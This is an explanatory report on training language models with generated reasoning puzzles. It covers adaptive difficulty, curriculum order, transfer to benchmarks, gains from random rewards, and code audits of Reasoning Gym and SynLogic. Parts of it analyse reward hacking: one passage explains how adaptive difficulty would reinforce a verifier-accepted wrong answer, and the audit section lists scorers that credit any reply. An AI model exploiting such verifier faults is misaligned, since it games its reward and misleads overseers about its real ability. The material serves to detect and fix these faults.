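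Two of the static ranges, 0–1 and 0–100, were weak baselines. Zeng and colleagues set the list length in Sorting to 3 × 1.1^d at difficulty level d, so levels 0 and 1 both give lists of about three numbers, while level 100 gives more than 41,000. From level 84 up, a list has more than 8,192 numbers, but the model could write at most 8,192 tokens per response, so about one problem in six from the 0–100 range was impossible to answer in full. The 0–20 range, with lists of up to about 20 numbers, was a much fairer comparison, and there the adaptive rule had little or no advantage on the trained environment.

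The case for adaptive difficulty is stronger with many environments, because a trainer can't easily choose a good range for each one by hand. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, with either adaptive difficulty or a static range of 0–20. No adaptive run went above level 12 in 400 steps, so the static range covered every level they reached. Adaptive training still did consistently better on the held-out environments.

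The static range also included many useless problems. At level 20, a Sudoku grid can be as large as 484 by 484. In an environment where the adaptive rule never got past level 0, static training drew 20 of every 21 problems from higher levels. The held-out test may also have favored adaptive training, because its problems came from levels 0 to 4, which made up less than a quarter of the static training data. However, levels aren't comparable across environments.

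In these experiments, the adaptive rule both chooses which levels the model practices in each environment and presents them from easy to hard. A static range of 0–20 does neither, so comparing it with the adaptive rule can't show which effect produced the gain.

### Does the order matter?

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the effect of order alone. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on three types of generated problems. In *chain* problems, each arithmetic step uses the result of the previous one. *Part-whole* problems combine many quantities in a single step. The third type is the puzzle about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. They compared uniform sampling with four schedules: one level at a time from easy to hard, the same from hard to easy, and two that started with only the easiest or only the hardest level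 and added the others in stages. Every schedule had the same number of model updates.

No schedule consistently beat uniform sampling, whether the researchers used GRPO, PPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm), or supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy after GRPO on problems much harder than any in training. In training, the chain problems had 1 to 5 steps and the part-whole problems had 2 to 10 quantities.

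| Model and test problems | Before training | Uniform sampling | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, chains of 11–18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chains of 11–18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, chains of 11–18 steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 16–19 quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 16–19 quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16–19 quantities | 51% | 59% | 58% |

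Training made a large difference in several of these cases, but the order of the problems made almost none, even where a curriculum seemed likely to help. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved only 4% of part-whole problems with ten quantities, so with eight rollouts only about 28% of groups would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. After training, it solved 94% under both schedules. The easier problems in the uniform mix probably taught the model enough to start solving the hard ones.

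These results don't directly contradict those of Zeng and colleagues. Mordig and colleagues used fixed schedules and acknowledge that adjusting difficulty to the model's performance might work better. Their training ranges were also narrow, so uniform sampling never included problems as extreme as a list of 41,000 numbers. Both sets of results would make sense if choosing levels the model can learn from matters a great deal and the order of those levels matters much less. Researchers could test this by recording every problem from an adaptive run and training a second model on the same problems in random order.

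Mordig and colleagues disagree more sharply with Stojanovski and colleagues, because both groups compared an easy-to-hard curriculum with uniform sampling on generated tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues found that the curriculum gave better final accuracy on one task, while Mordig and colleagues found no consistent difference across three problem types and several models. The second experiment is better evidence about final accuracy because it was broader. However, it didn't measure how quickly the models learned, so a curriculum might still save time.

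*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyzes when a curriculum, which trains in stages, needs fewer samples than training directly on the hardest problems. It proves, for its own model of reasoning, that stages help if and only if their combined difficulty is no greater, up to constant factors, than the difficulty of the final target for the untrained model. For example, suppose the untrained model solves the target once in a million attempts. If three stages each have a success rate of one in 100 once the model has learned the previous stage, it needs about 300 attempts to find one success at every stage. If the untrained model already solves the target once in five attempts, stages can't reduce the number of attempts by much. An advantage over direct training doesn't imply an advantage over a uniform mix of difficulties, because the mix also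 includes easy problems.

### Alternatives to a threshold

RLVE's rule ignores how far a model is from 90%. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, instead adjust the level in proportion to the gap between the model's accuracy and a target:

d_new = d + β(acc − τ), limited to the range from 0 to D

Here acc is the model's current accuracy in the environment, τ is the target, β controls the size of the adjustment, and D is the highest level. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, six correct rollouts out of eight raise the level by 0.5, and eight failures lower it by 1. Levels can be fractions, so for a level of 2.3 and ten problems, the program generates seven problems at level 2 and three at level 3.

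A 50% success rate maximizes the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect rollouts. RLVE keeps the model at a level until it reaches 90%, but this reduces the chance only moderately, because with 16 rollouts a problem with a 90% success rate still gives a mixed group 81% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also rotate environments. The model trains on 64 at a time, drawn from a pool of 2,739 that they built from programming problems. The system replaces an environment if its level has shown no upward trend over ten steps, its accuracy has been zero for five steps, or its level has been at the maximum for five steps. Replaced environments return to the pool and may be used again.

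In tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, the full system did better than versions with random difficulty or without rotation. This further supports choosing levels by the model's success rate. It doesn't show that a proportional rule works better than a threshold like RLVE's, because random difficulty is a much weaker alternative.

Other researchers keep the hard problems and help the model solve them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples many answers to find problems at the edge of what the model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on a few of them, so that some rollouts succeed and GRPO can learn from the difference between successes and failures. The resulting model improved more consistently on pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, than a model trained with ordinary RLVR. This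 approach could help with fixed problems that have no difficulty setting, but it needs a source of good guidance.

### How verifier errors disturb the rule

All these rules rely on the verifier to measure accuracy. The effects described here follow from the algorithms and are not reported results. If a model's true accuracy is q, the accuracy that RLVE's rule observes is, on average,

a/b = q(1 − ρ−) + (1 − q)ρ+

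With no false positives and ρ− = 5%, the model needs a true accuracy of about 95% to reach an observed 90%. At ρ− = 10%, it needs 100%. If ρ− is higher, even a perfect model scores below 90% on average, so the level rises only by luck.

How often a model passes a check despite verifier errors depends on the kind of error. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct rollouts at random, a perfect model passes only about one check in 1,000. If the verifier rejects every answer to 20% of the problems, the model passes when none of the eight top-level problems is affected, which happens about 17% of the time, so the difficulty level rises slowly. In both cases, the environment looks harder for the model than it is.

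False positives have the opposite effect. With ρ+ = 50% and no false negatives, a model with a true accuracy of 80% appears to reach 90% and moves to a harder level too early. A verifier that accepts everything raises the level at every check. The model learns nothing from these problems because all rollouts get the same reward, even though the rising level suggests progress.

An exploitable false positive could do more harm. Suppose a model starts producing a kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. As it does so more often, the observed accuracy passes 90% and the difficulty level rises. Correct answers become rarer on the harder problems, but the exploit works as well as before. Rollouts that use it therefore gain a larger advantage over attempts to solve the problem, and adaptive difficulty reinforces the exploit.

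Xu and colleagues' rule responds differently to the same faults. With a 50% target and ρ− = 20%, the level settles where the model's true accuracy is 62.5%, so the problems are somewhat too easy but training continues. If the verifier accepts everything, the level climbs to its maximum, and the system retires the environment after five steps at that level. The system also retires an environment whose verifier rejects everything. Retirement is temporary, however, so the faulty environment can return.

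*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safeguard to a similar rule for design tasks, where a learned judge supplies part of the reward. A second score, from an expert or a separate judge, is not used for training. If the judge's reward rises while the second score stays flat, the system removes the environment from training until a person reviews it. For a generated puzzle, an independently written second verifier could serve the same purpose if it didn't share the first one's faults.

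A difficulty level that never rises also needs investigation. At least one of Zeng and colleagues' environments was still at level 0 after 400 steps. Its problems may have been too hard for the model, but a verifier that rejected correct answers would have produced the same result. Someone would have to read the rejected answers or inspect the code to find out which happened.

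## Training experiments on transfer to other tasks

A rising difficulty level usually means a model is getting better at one kind of generated problem. Few developers need a model that can sort short lists by hand, so the case for this training depends on *transfer*, an improvement on tasks the model did not practice. Some experiments test a model on tasks similar to those it trained on, and others use established benchmarks that other people wrote. Transfer to less similar tasks is more valuable but harder to attribute to better reasoning.

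### Other tasks in the same category

Stojanovski and colleagues ran the closest test on five of Reasoning Gym's categories. For each category, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a mix of tasks, then tested it on a held-out task from the same category. They describe three runs on the same 50 problems. The paper gives no standard errors for these scores, so the last column below is a rough estimate.

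| Category | Before training | After training | Gain, in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | +11.7 | 3.5 to 6.1 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | +7.4 | 5.7 to 9.9 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | +6.3 | 3.0 to 5.1 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | +3.3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | +2.0 | 5.7 to 9.8 |

The estimate comes from the formula

√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

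where p₀ and p₁ are the accuracies before and after training. The lower figure treats all 150 answers as independent (n = 150). The higher one assumes that the three runs always agree on a problem, so that only the 50 problems count. A gain of about twice its standard error is unlikely to be chance. Algebra meets that standard easily with the lower figure and almost meets it with the higher one. Arithmetic and games meet it only with the lower figure, and the gains in algorithms and cognition could easily be noise.

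These errors may be somewhat too large, because both models answered the same problems. The test may also have been bigger than the description suggests. No number of correct answers out of 150 gives 89.7%, but all ten percentages in the table are possible with a total of 300. Doubling the test would cut the errors by about 30%, which would be enough to establish the result for algebra but not for algorithms or cognition.

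The five results together are stronger evidence than most of them are separately. If training had no effect, all five changes would be positive only about one time in 32. But a model that had only learned to present its answers properly could also improve in every category.

### Other categories

In a second experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four categories and tested each model on other categories. The table gives the change in points for each combination they report. ARC is a set of abstract grid puzzles.

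| Test category | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| ARC | 6.5% | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
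| Geometry | 0.8% | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Thirteen of the 16 changes are positive, and several are larger than any gain within a category. Stojanovski and colleagues call this strong evidence of transferable reasoning. They suggest, for example, that practice in following procedures on algorithmic tasks also helps with algebra and geometry.

The largest gains, of 29.1, 22.3 and 21.8 points, are too big to be explained by chance. The paper doesn't give the number of test problems for this experiment, but each of these gains would exceed twice its standard error even with only 50. The test was probably larger, because the three geometry scores correspond exactly to 5, 41 and 139 correct answers out of 600, which would fit three runs of 50 problems from each of the four geometry tasks. If every category had 50 problems per task, all the gains of six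 points or more would be well outside sampling error. The two falls on ARC would still be within it, so they are weak evidence that training on algebra or games does harm.

Excluding tests on a model's own training category, only 16 of the table's 29 cells contain results. If the missing results were mostly near zero, transfer between categories would look much less general.

Better reasoning may also not explain all of the gain. The untrained model solved less than 1% of the geometry problems, and training on tasks such as counting letters and rotating matrices raised this to 23%. The model may have learned to work through a procedure carefully, but it may also have learned to follow output instructions. The geometry prompts have strict rules about rounding and about how to write angles and coordinates, and training gave a separate reward for proper formatting. Following these instructions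 better would raise the model's score even if it got no better at geometry.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how large such an effect can be by comparing published base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with answer extractors from public evaluation code and once with an extractor that also accepts an answer stated in ordinary text. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the second extractor. The other 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from trained models putting their answers in a box, where the public extractors looked first. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%.

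The 82% figure may not apply to Reasoning Gym's gains, because the share due to formatting depends on how the untrained model formats its answers, the prompt and the extractor. Lyu found almost no formatting effect with a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. With extractors that read only the box, the effect was also close to zero on free-form mathematics, where both versions of the smaller models used the box. Anyone with the stored outputs could check Reasoning Gym's results in the same way, without retraining any models.

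### Held-out environments

Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on more environments improves a model's transfer to new ones. They reused the test from their difficulty experiments, which has 2,500 problems from 50 environments set aside at random. They trained on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of RLVE-Gym's other environments, with difficulty that adapted to the model. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, the set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added graphs, logic and geometry.

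Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. Two had already been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, and two had not. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with the number of training environments. The paper shows these results as curves without exact scores, but the standard error on a test of 2,500 problems is only about one point.

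All models had the same training setup, so a model trained on 256 environments got far fewer problems from each one than a model trained on four. The benefit must therefore come from variety and not from extra practice, which a single generator could have supplied without limit. NVIDIA found a similar pattern with Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model. Training on a single environment worsened its results on other benchmarks, but training on many environments together did not.

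Variety could help for two different reasons. A model may learn general habits, such as checking its work, that are useful in an unfamiliar task. Or a larger collection may simply be more likely to include something close to each test task. Several held-out environments have close relatives among the 256, at least by name:

| Held-out environment | Training environment |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
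| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |
| SubsetSumSequence | SubsetSum |

A random split makes such pairs likely, because it produces a test set that resembles the training set. The same team wrote every environment, took a large share of them from programming competitions, and used similar instructions for formatting answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can transfer skills to new tasks in the same style. Researchers could test how much of the gain depends on closely related training environments by comparing the gains on held-out environments that have one and those that don't. A harder test would be to train a model on RLVE-Gym and evaluate it on another team's suite, after removing shared tasks such as Sudoku.

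### Mathematics benchmarks

Testing on outside benchmarks avoids the problem of training and test tasks having the same authors. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. MATH consists of competition problems and is harder than GSM8K. This time the paper gives the standard error of each score, and the table combines these errors.

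| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain, in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.6% | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% | +1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% | +9.7 | 0.9 |

Each GSM8K gain is only about a third of its standard error, although Stojanovski and colleagues describe the gains as "modest but consistent". Llama's gain on MATH could also be due to chance. Qwen's gain on MATH, which is about ten times its standard error, is therefore the only evidence of transfer from Reasoning Gym to outside benchmarks.

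The prompts may help explain that result. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, which show a model how to lay out its answer, while the MATH prompts included none. A model that had only learned to present its work better would therefore gain more on MATH. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and content, so this pattern is only suggestive.

The comparison between the models is also confounded. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the Llama model for 800 steps and the Qwen model for 600, and they used separate training code for Qwen. The gap could reflect the models, the code or both. Results from 2025 give a particular reason to suspect the Qwen model.

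### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Lyu's survey of research on verifier errors, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Lyu also reports that rewarding the model for putting an answer in a box produced about half of that gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

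A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what that is. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, the limit on how far one GRPO step may change the model. They argue that clipping favors behavior that is already common, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in code, and this tends to give better answers. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to contamination. They found that the model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on their newly generated calculations.

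Other researchers doubt both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across possible next words. A model that concentrates probability on the most likely words will do better if those words are usually right.

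The prompt can also affect the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a math problem. The outcomes differed sharply, although neither prompt contained a real problem. The paper suggests that an instruction can elicit useful behavior, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

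After *Spurious Rewards*, a gain as large as Reasoning Gym's 9.7 points by a Qwen model on MATH needs a control run before anyone can call it learned reasoning. The results don't show that this gain is spurious, though. Reasoning Gym used correct rewards and a general 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, but its instruction-tuned version gained very little. They also found that the base model's starting accuracy was probably too low because the test conditions did not suit it, so some of its improvement may have been recovery from a poor start.

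The table lists controls that would separate the main explanations. Stojanovski and colleagues' transfer tables compare each trained model only with the untrained one.

| Control | Result that would support learned reasoning |
|---|---|
| Train on the same generated problems with random rewards | Most of the gain disappears |
| Train on them with a reward for format only | Most of the gain disappears |
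| Give the untrained model worked examples, or score all outputs with a second extractor | The trained model keeps its lead |
| Test on competition problems published after the model | The gain remains |
| Train Llama and Qwen with the same code for the same number of steps | Both models improve |

Each training control would need several random seeds, because a random reward can improve a model in one run and harm it in the next. The third control needs no training, so it makes sense to run it first.

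### RLVE on six benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues also trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 of their environments. This model's progress had stalled after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 fixed problems. They tested the newly trained model on six outside benchmarks: four in mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench), one in programming (LiveCodeBench) and one in general reasoning (BBEH).

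Training a model for about 1,100 more GPU hours in RLVE-Gym raised its average benchmark score by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised the score by 0.49 points. None of the RLVE-Gym environments had been designed to resemble a benchmark.

The comparison favors RLVE, however, because the alternative was further training on data that had already stopped helping. Almost any suitable new data might have done better. Another team also carried out the continued run and supplied the finished model, so the two runs may differ in more than their data. Zeng and colleagues don't mention repeating either run.

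Their second experiment is better controlled. They trained one copy of OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, in RLVE-Gym and another on DeepMath-103K, the costly mathematics dataset mentioned earlier. Both runs used the same training setup and number of steps. The RLVE copy scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, general reasoning, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and about equally well on the AIME. The gains that some models make even with random rewards can't easily explain this difference, because both runs started from the same model and used correct rewards. The comparison doesn't show whether variety or adaptive difficulty caused the difference, since DeepMath-103K has neither puzzles nor adjustable levels.

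A 2-point lead is also modest, and small differences on the AIME mean little because it has only 30 problems a year. The result matters mainly because RLVE-Gym's problems are so easy to produce. If generated puzzles can match a specialized dataset on mathematics and beat it on other tasks, developers can use them to supplement fixed data when it runs out.

### Supervised training on four suites

All the experiments described so far used reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues instead trained models to reproduce the generated answers, and compared four collections using the same training setup: their own Reasoning Core, Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Procedural Warmup, a set of abstract symbol tasks. They trained SmolLM3-3B-Base, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,400 updates on a mixture of web text and instruction data. In four of the five conditions, generated problems replaced 20% of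 the tokens. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

| Generated data | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 |

The questions in DROP are about a passage and often require counting or arithmetic. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. LogiQA is a logic test, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles, and BBH-test is a collection of algorithmic tasks.

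Training on Reasoning Core raised scores on DROP by 8.6 points, about 15 times the standard error estimated from the spread between seeds. Training on Reasoning Gym raised them by 6.1 points. On the other three benchmarks, Reasoning Core produced gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points, each a little over two standard errors. Reasoning Gym had no effect on LogiQA and lowered scores on BBH-test by 2.9 points, more than chance would readily explain. A suite's average effect can therefore hide a large benefit on one benchmark and harm on another.

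Answer format may again have contributed to the F1 result on DROP, because Reasoning Core's answers are short by design and F1 penalizes unnecessary words. Sileo and colleagues' main measure is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. To guard against format effects on that measure, they check that the model did not get worse at long responses, but this check applies less directly to F1.

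The ranking of the suites is less certain than the finding that generated data can help. Sileo and colleagues wrote one of the four collections and repeatedly corrected it during development based on the training results of smaller models. They chose the learning rates in trial runs on Reasoning Gym, which if anything favored that suite. But they also discarded examples longer than 1,024 tokens and trained on a single stored answer per example, which suits a suite with compact, canonical answers. The experiment also doesn't test Reasoning Gym and SynLogic with reinforcement learning, which they were designed for.

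A smaller experiment compared Reasoning Core and Reasoning Gym under GRPO. After 6,000 steps, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 38.6% on BBH-test with Reasoning Core and 23.1% with Reasoning Gym. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 62.5% and 43.2%. Sileo and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the Reasoning Gym model ended below its starting score on MMLU. They attribute this to an unstable run and draw no conclusion about which suite is better. The result does show how much a single training run can affect scores. Stojanovski and colleagues used the same model, and their standard errors cover only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs.

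Sileo and colleagues also trained small models on one Reasoning Gym task at a time. Tasks on which a model made partial progress tended to transfer better than those it mastered, although the difference was just within the margin of error. Grid puzzles such as Sudoku transferred poorly. When they trained on only the 50 tasks that had looked most useful on a development test, results on LogiQA were better than with the full suite, but most other results were worse. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that training on a wider range of tasks helps, and suggests that one benchmark is a poor guide for choosing tasks.

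Sileo and colleagues also replaced the short answers in the parsing and shortest-path tasks with correct step-by-step records of a standard algorithm. Models trained on these records did consistently worse on the development tests, even with the same training budget. Learning to predict an algorithm's result apparently transferred better than learning to reproduce its steps, at least for these tasks and models of this size.

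### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, then

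pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, for example, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%.

An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. The base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. The trained model has a 90% chance per attempt on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

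| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), across several model families, algorithms and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also report that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas *distillation*, training on the output of a stronger model, can add new patterns of reasoning.

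*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes a similar claim. Both positions may be right about different kinds of training, since a short run on familiar problems could mostly sharpen existing skills while a long run on varied tasks could go further. RLVE's gain over ProRL-1.5B-v2 doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Zeng and colleagues measured average accuracy on most benchmarks and pass@8 on LiveCodeBench, not success over hundreds of attempts.

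Part of the dispute is about what it means to say that a model "can" solve a problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a base model could produce any solution given enough attempts. With binary rewards, GRPO can't learn from a problem the model never solves, but practice on easier levels may raise the success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Either way, the improvement is useful to someone who needs one correct answer.

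A low score before training is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, as Stojanovski and colleagues' result on games illustrates. The untrained model got 0 of 150 answers right, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A model that succeeded 2% of the time on each problem would solve 87% of them within 100 attempts. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the rise from 0% to 3.3% shows training creating entirely new capabilities, but they would have had to sample the untrained model many more times to show this.

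Generated problems are well suited to this kind of test. A long path through a graph is almost impossible to guess, whereas AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. A generator can also raise the difficulty until the base model fails every time in thousands of attempts. The measurement depends heavily on the verifier, though, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive. If a verifier accepted 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that never found a correct one would still have a pass@100 of about 63%.

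## Audits of generator and verifier code

A false-positive rate like the 1% in that example isn't written in an environment's code, so someone has to look for the errors. An auditor can read the programs that generate and grade the problems, or submit answers already known to be right or wrong and check how the verifier scores them.

### The audit of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic

Sileo and colleagues developed an audit procedure for their own tasks in Reasoning Core and then applied it to the other collections in their training comparison. A language model, first GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6, examined each task's source code, prompts, stored answers and scorer. Separately, a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered sampled problems at difficulty levels 0 and 1 without extended reasoning. The auditors chose easy problems because errors in them are easier to spot and isolate.

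Any reply that earned less than full reward went to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and then to a person. The auditors reproduced each confirmed fault by hand, rather than taking a model's opinion as proof, and reduced it to a minimal example. They also wrote a regression test that fails if a later code change brings the fault back.

Answering problems exposes a verifier that rejects correct answers, because good replies lose reward. A verifier that accepts everything gives every reply full reward, so none goes to review. An auditor can find that fault only by reading the code or deliberately submitting wrong answers.

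Sileo and colleagues confirmed material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks (about 12%) and in nine of SynLogic's own generators. They don't state how many SynLogic generators they examined, so we can't calculate a defect rate for SynLogic. They counted a defect only if, under the default settings, it produced a wrong or incomplete stored answer, gave credit for wrong replies, or made the prompt describe a different problem from the one the program solved.

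### Where the faults lie

A fault can be in the generator, the wording of the prompt, the reference answer or the scorer. The audit found examples of each.

| Task | Suite | What goes wrong | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futoshiki | SynLogic | the puzzle's constraints can contradict the stored solution | generator |
| Powers | Reasoning Gym | negative numbers appear without parentheses | wording |
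| Integration | Reasoning Gym | the stored answer can be an integral that nobody has solved | reference answer |
| Game of Life | Reasoning Gym | any non-empty reply gets full credit | scorer |

Futoshiki is a number puzzle in which no number repeats in a row or column, and "<" and ">" signs between some cells show which number is larger. SynLogic's generator fills a grid correctly but then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. Each sign has a 50% chance of being right, so with the default four signs, the stored solution satisfies its puzzle only (1/2)^4 = 6.25% of the time. The other puzzles may have a different solution or, like the impossible River Crossing cases in *The Illusion of Thinking*, none.

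In the powers task, the program computes (−2)^2 = 4, but the prompt shows −2^2, which by the usual convention means −(2^2), or −4. With whole-number exponents, a model that follows the convention is marked wrong only when the exponent is even, because the two readings otherwise give the same answer.

The integration fault begins in the code that builds the problem. One branch creates new functions named "sin" and "cos" that SymPy does not treat as the trigonometric functions. SymPy may then be unable to integrate the expression, and the stored answer becomes "the integral of f", where f is the function in the question. The verifier differentiates an answer and checks whether the result is f. Differentiating "the integral of f" gives f, so the verifier accepts this unevaluated integral. A routine test that the stored answer receives full credit would therefore pass despite the fault. Zeng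 and colleagues' integration environment avoids the problem by starting from the solution.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and the model's task is to determine whether a pattern will halt. The stored answer is the text "True" or "False". The scorer converts both this text and the model's reply with Python's `bool` function, which returns `True` for any non-empty text, including "False". Any non-empty reply therefore earns full credit, even "I don't know", so the false-positive rate ρ+ is 100% for non-empty replies.

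Several other defects are logic errors in the program that computes the answer. Reasoning Gym's syllogism task labels some invalid arguments as valid because its checker omits one of the classical rules. An argument of the form "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" breaks that rule. SynLogic's arithmetic task evaluates repeated powers from left to right, so it would compute 2^3^2 as 8^2 = 64 instead of the conventional 2^9 = 512. SynLogic's star puzzle has a hard-coded 4 × 4 solution in which two stars touch diagonally, which the puzzle's rules forbid. The generator has a function that would have caught this, but the branch with the hard-coded grid never calls it.

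SynLogic's Minesweeper task can penalize better reasoning. The model is prompted to find every hidden cell that must contain a mine, but the program finds only those that follow from the simplest rule, where the number of unknown cells around a clue equals the number of mines still missing. A model that combines several clues may correctly find more mines, so its answer won't match the stored one.

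These defects affect very different shares of the problems. The Game of Life scorer is wrong on every instance, whereas Reasoning Gym's calendar task is wrong only when an interval of business days runs into the next year, because the prompt prints the starting year for both dates. One of Reasoning Gym's geometry tasks sometimes describes a convex polygon that can't exist, since the missing angle exceeds 180°. A model that uses the standard angle-sum formula would still get the stored answer, so this defect probably has little effect. The 12% figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't directly measure the share of rewards that are wrong.

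### Tasks with several valid answers

Sileo and colleagues separately list tasks that have more than one valid answer but store only one, six in Reasoning Gym and ten in SynLogic. They don't count these as material defects, because a more general verifier could accept the other valid answers.

The distinction matters less to someone who uses Reasoning Gym without modifying it, because its scorers for these six tasks reject valid alternatives. In one task, the model must find an input that makes a program produce a given output. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct. The scorer never runs the program on the model's answer, so it would reject whichever of the two isn't stored. In the number puzzle Survo, the scorer compares the reply cell by cell with one stored grid. The naive Sudoku verifier rejected a valid solution for the same reason.

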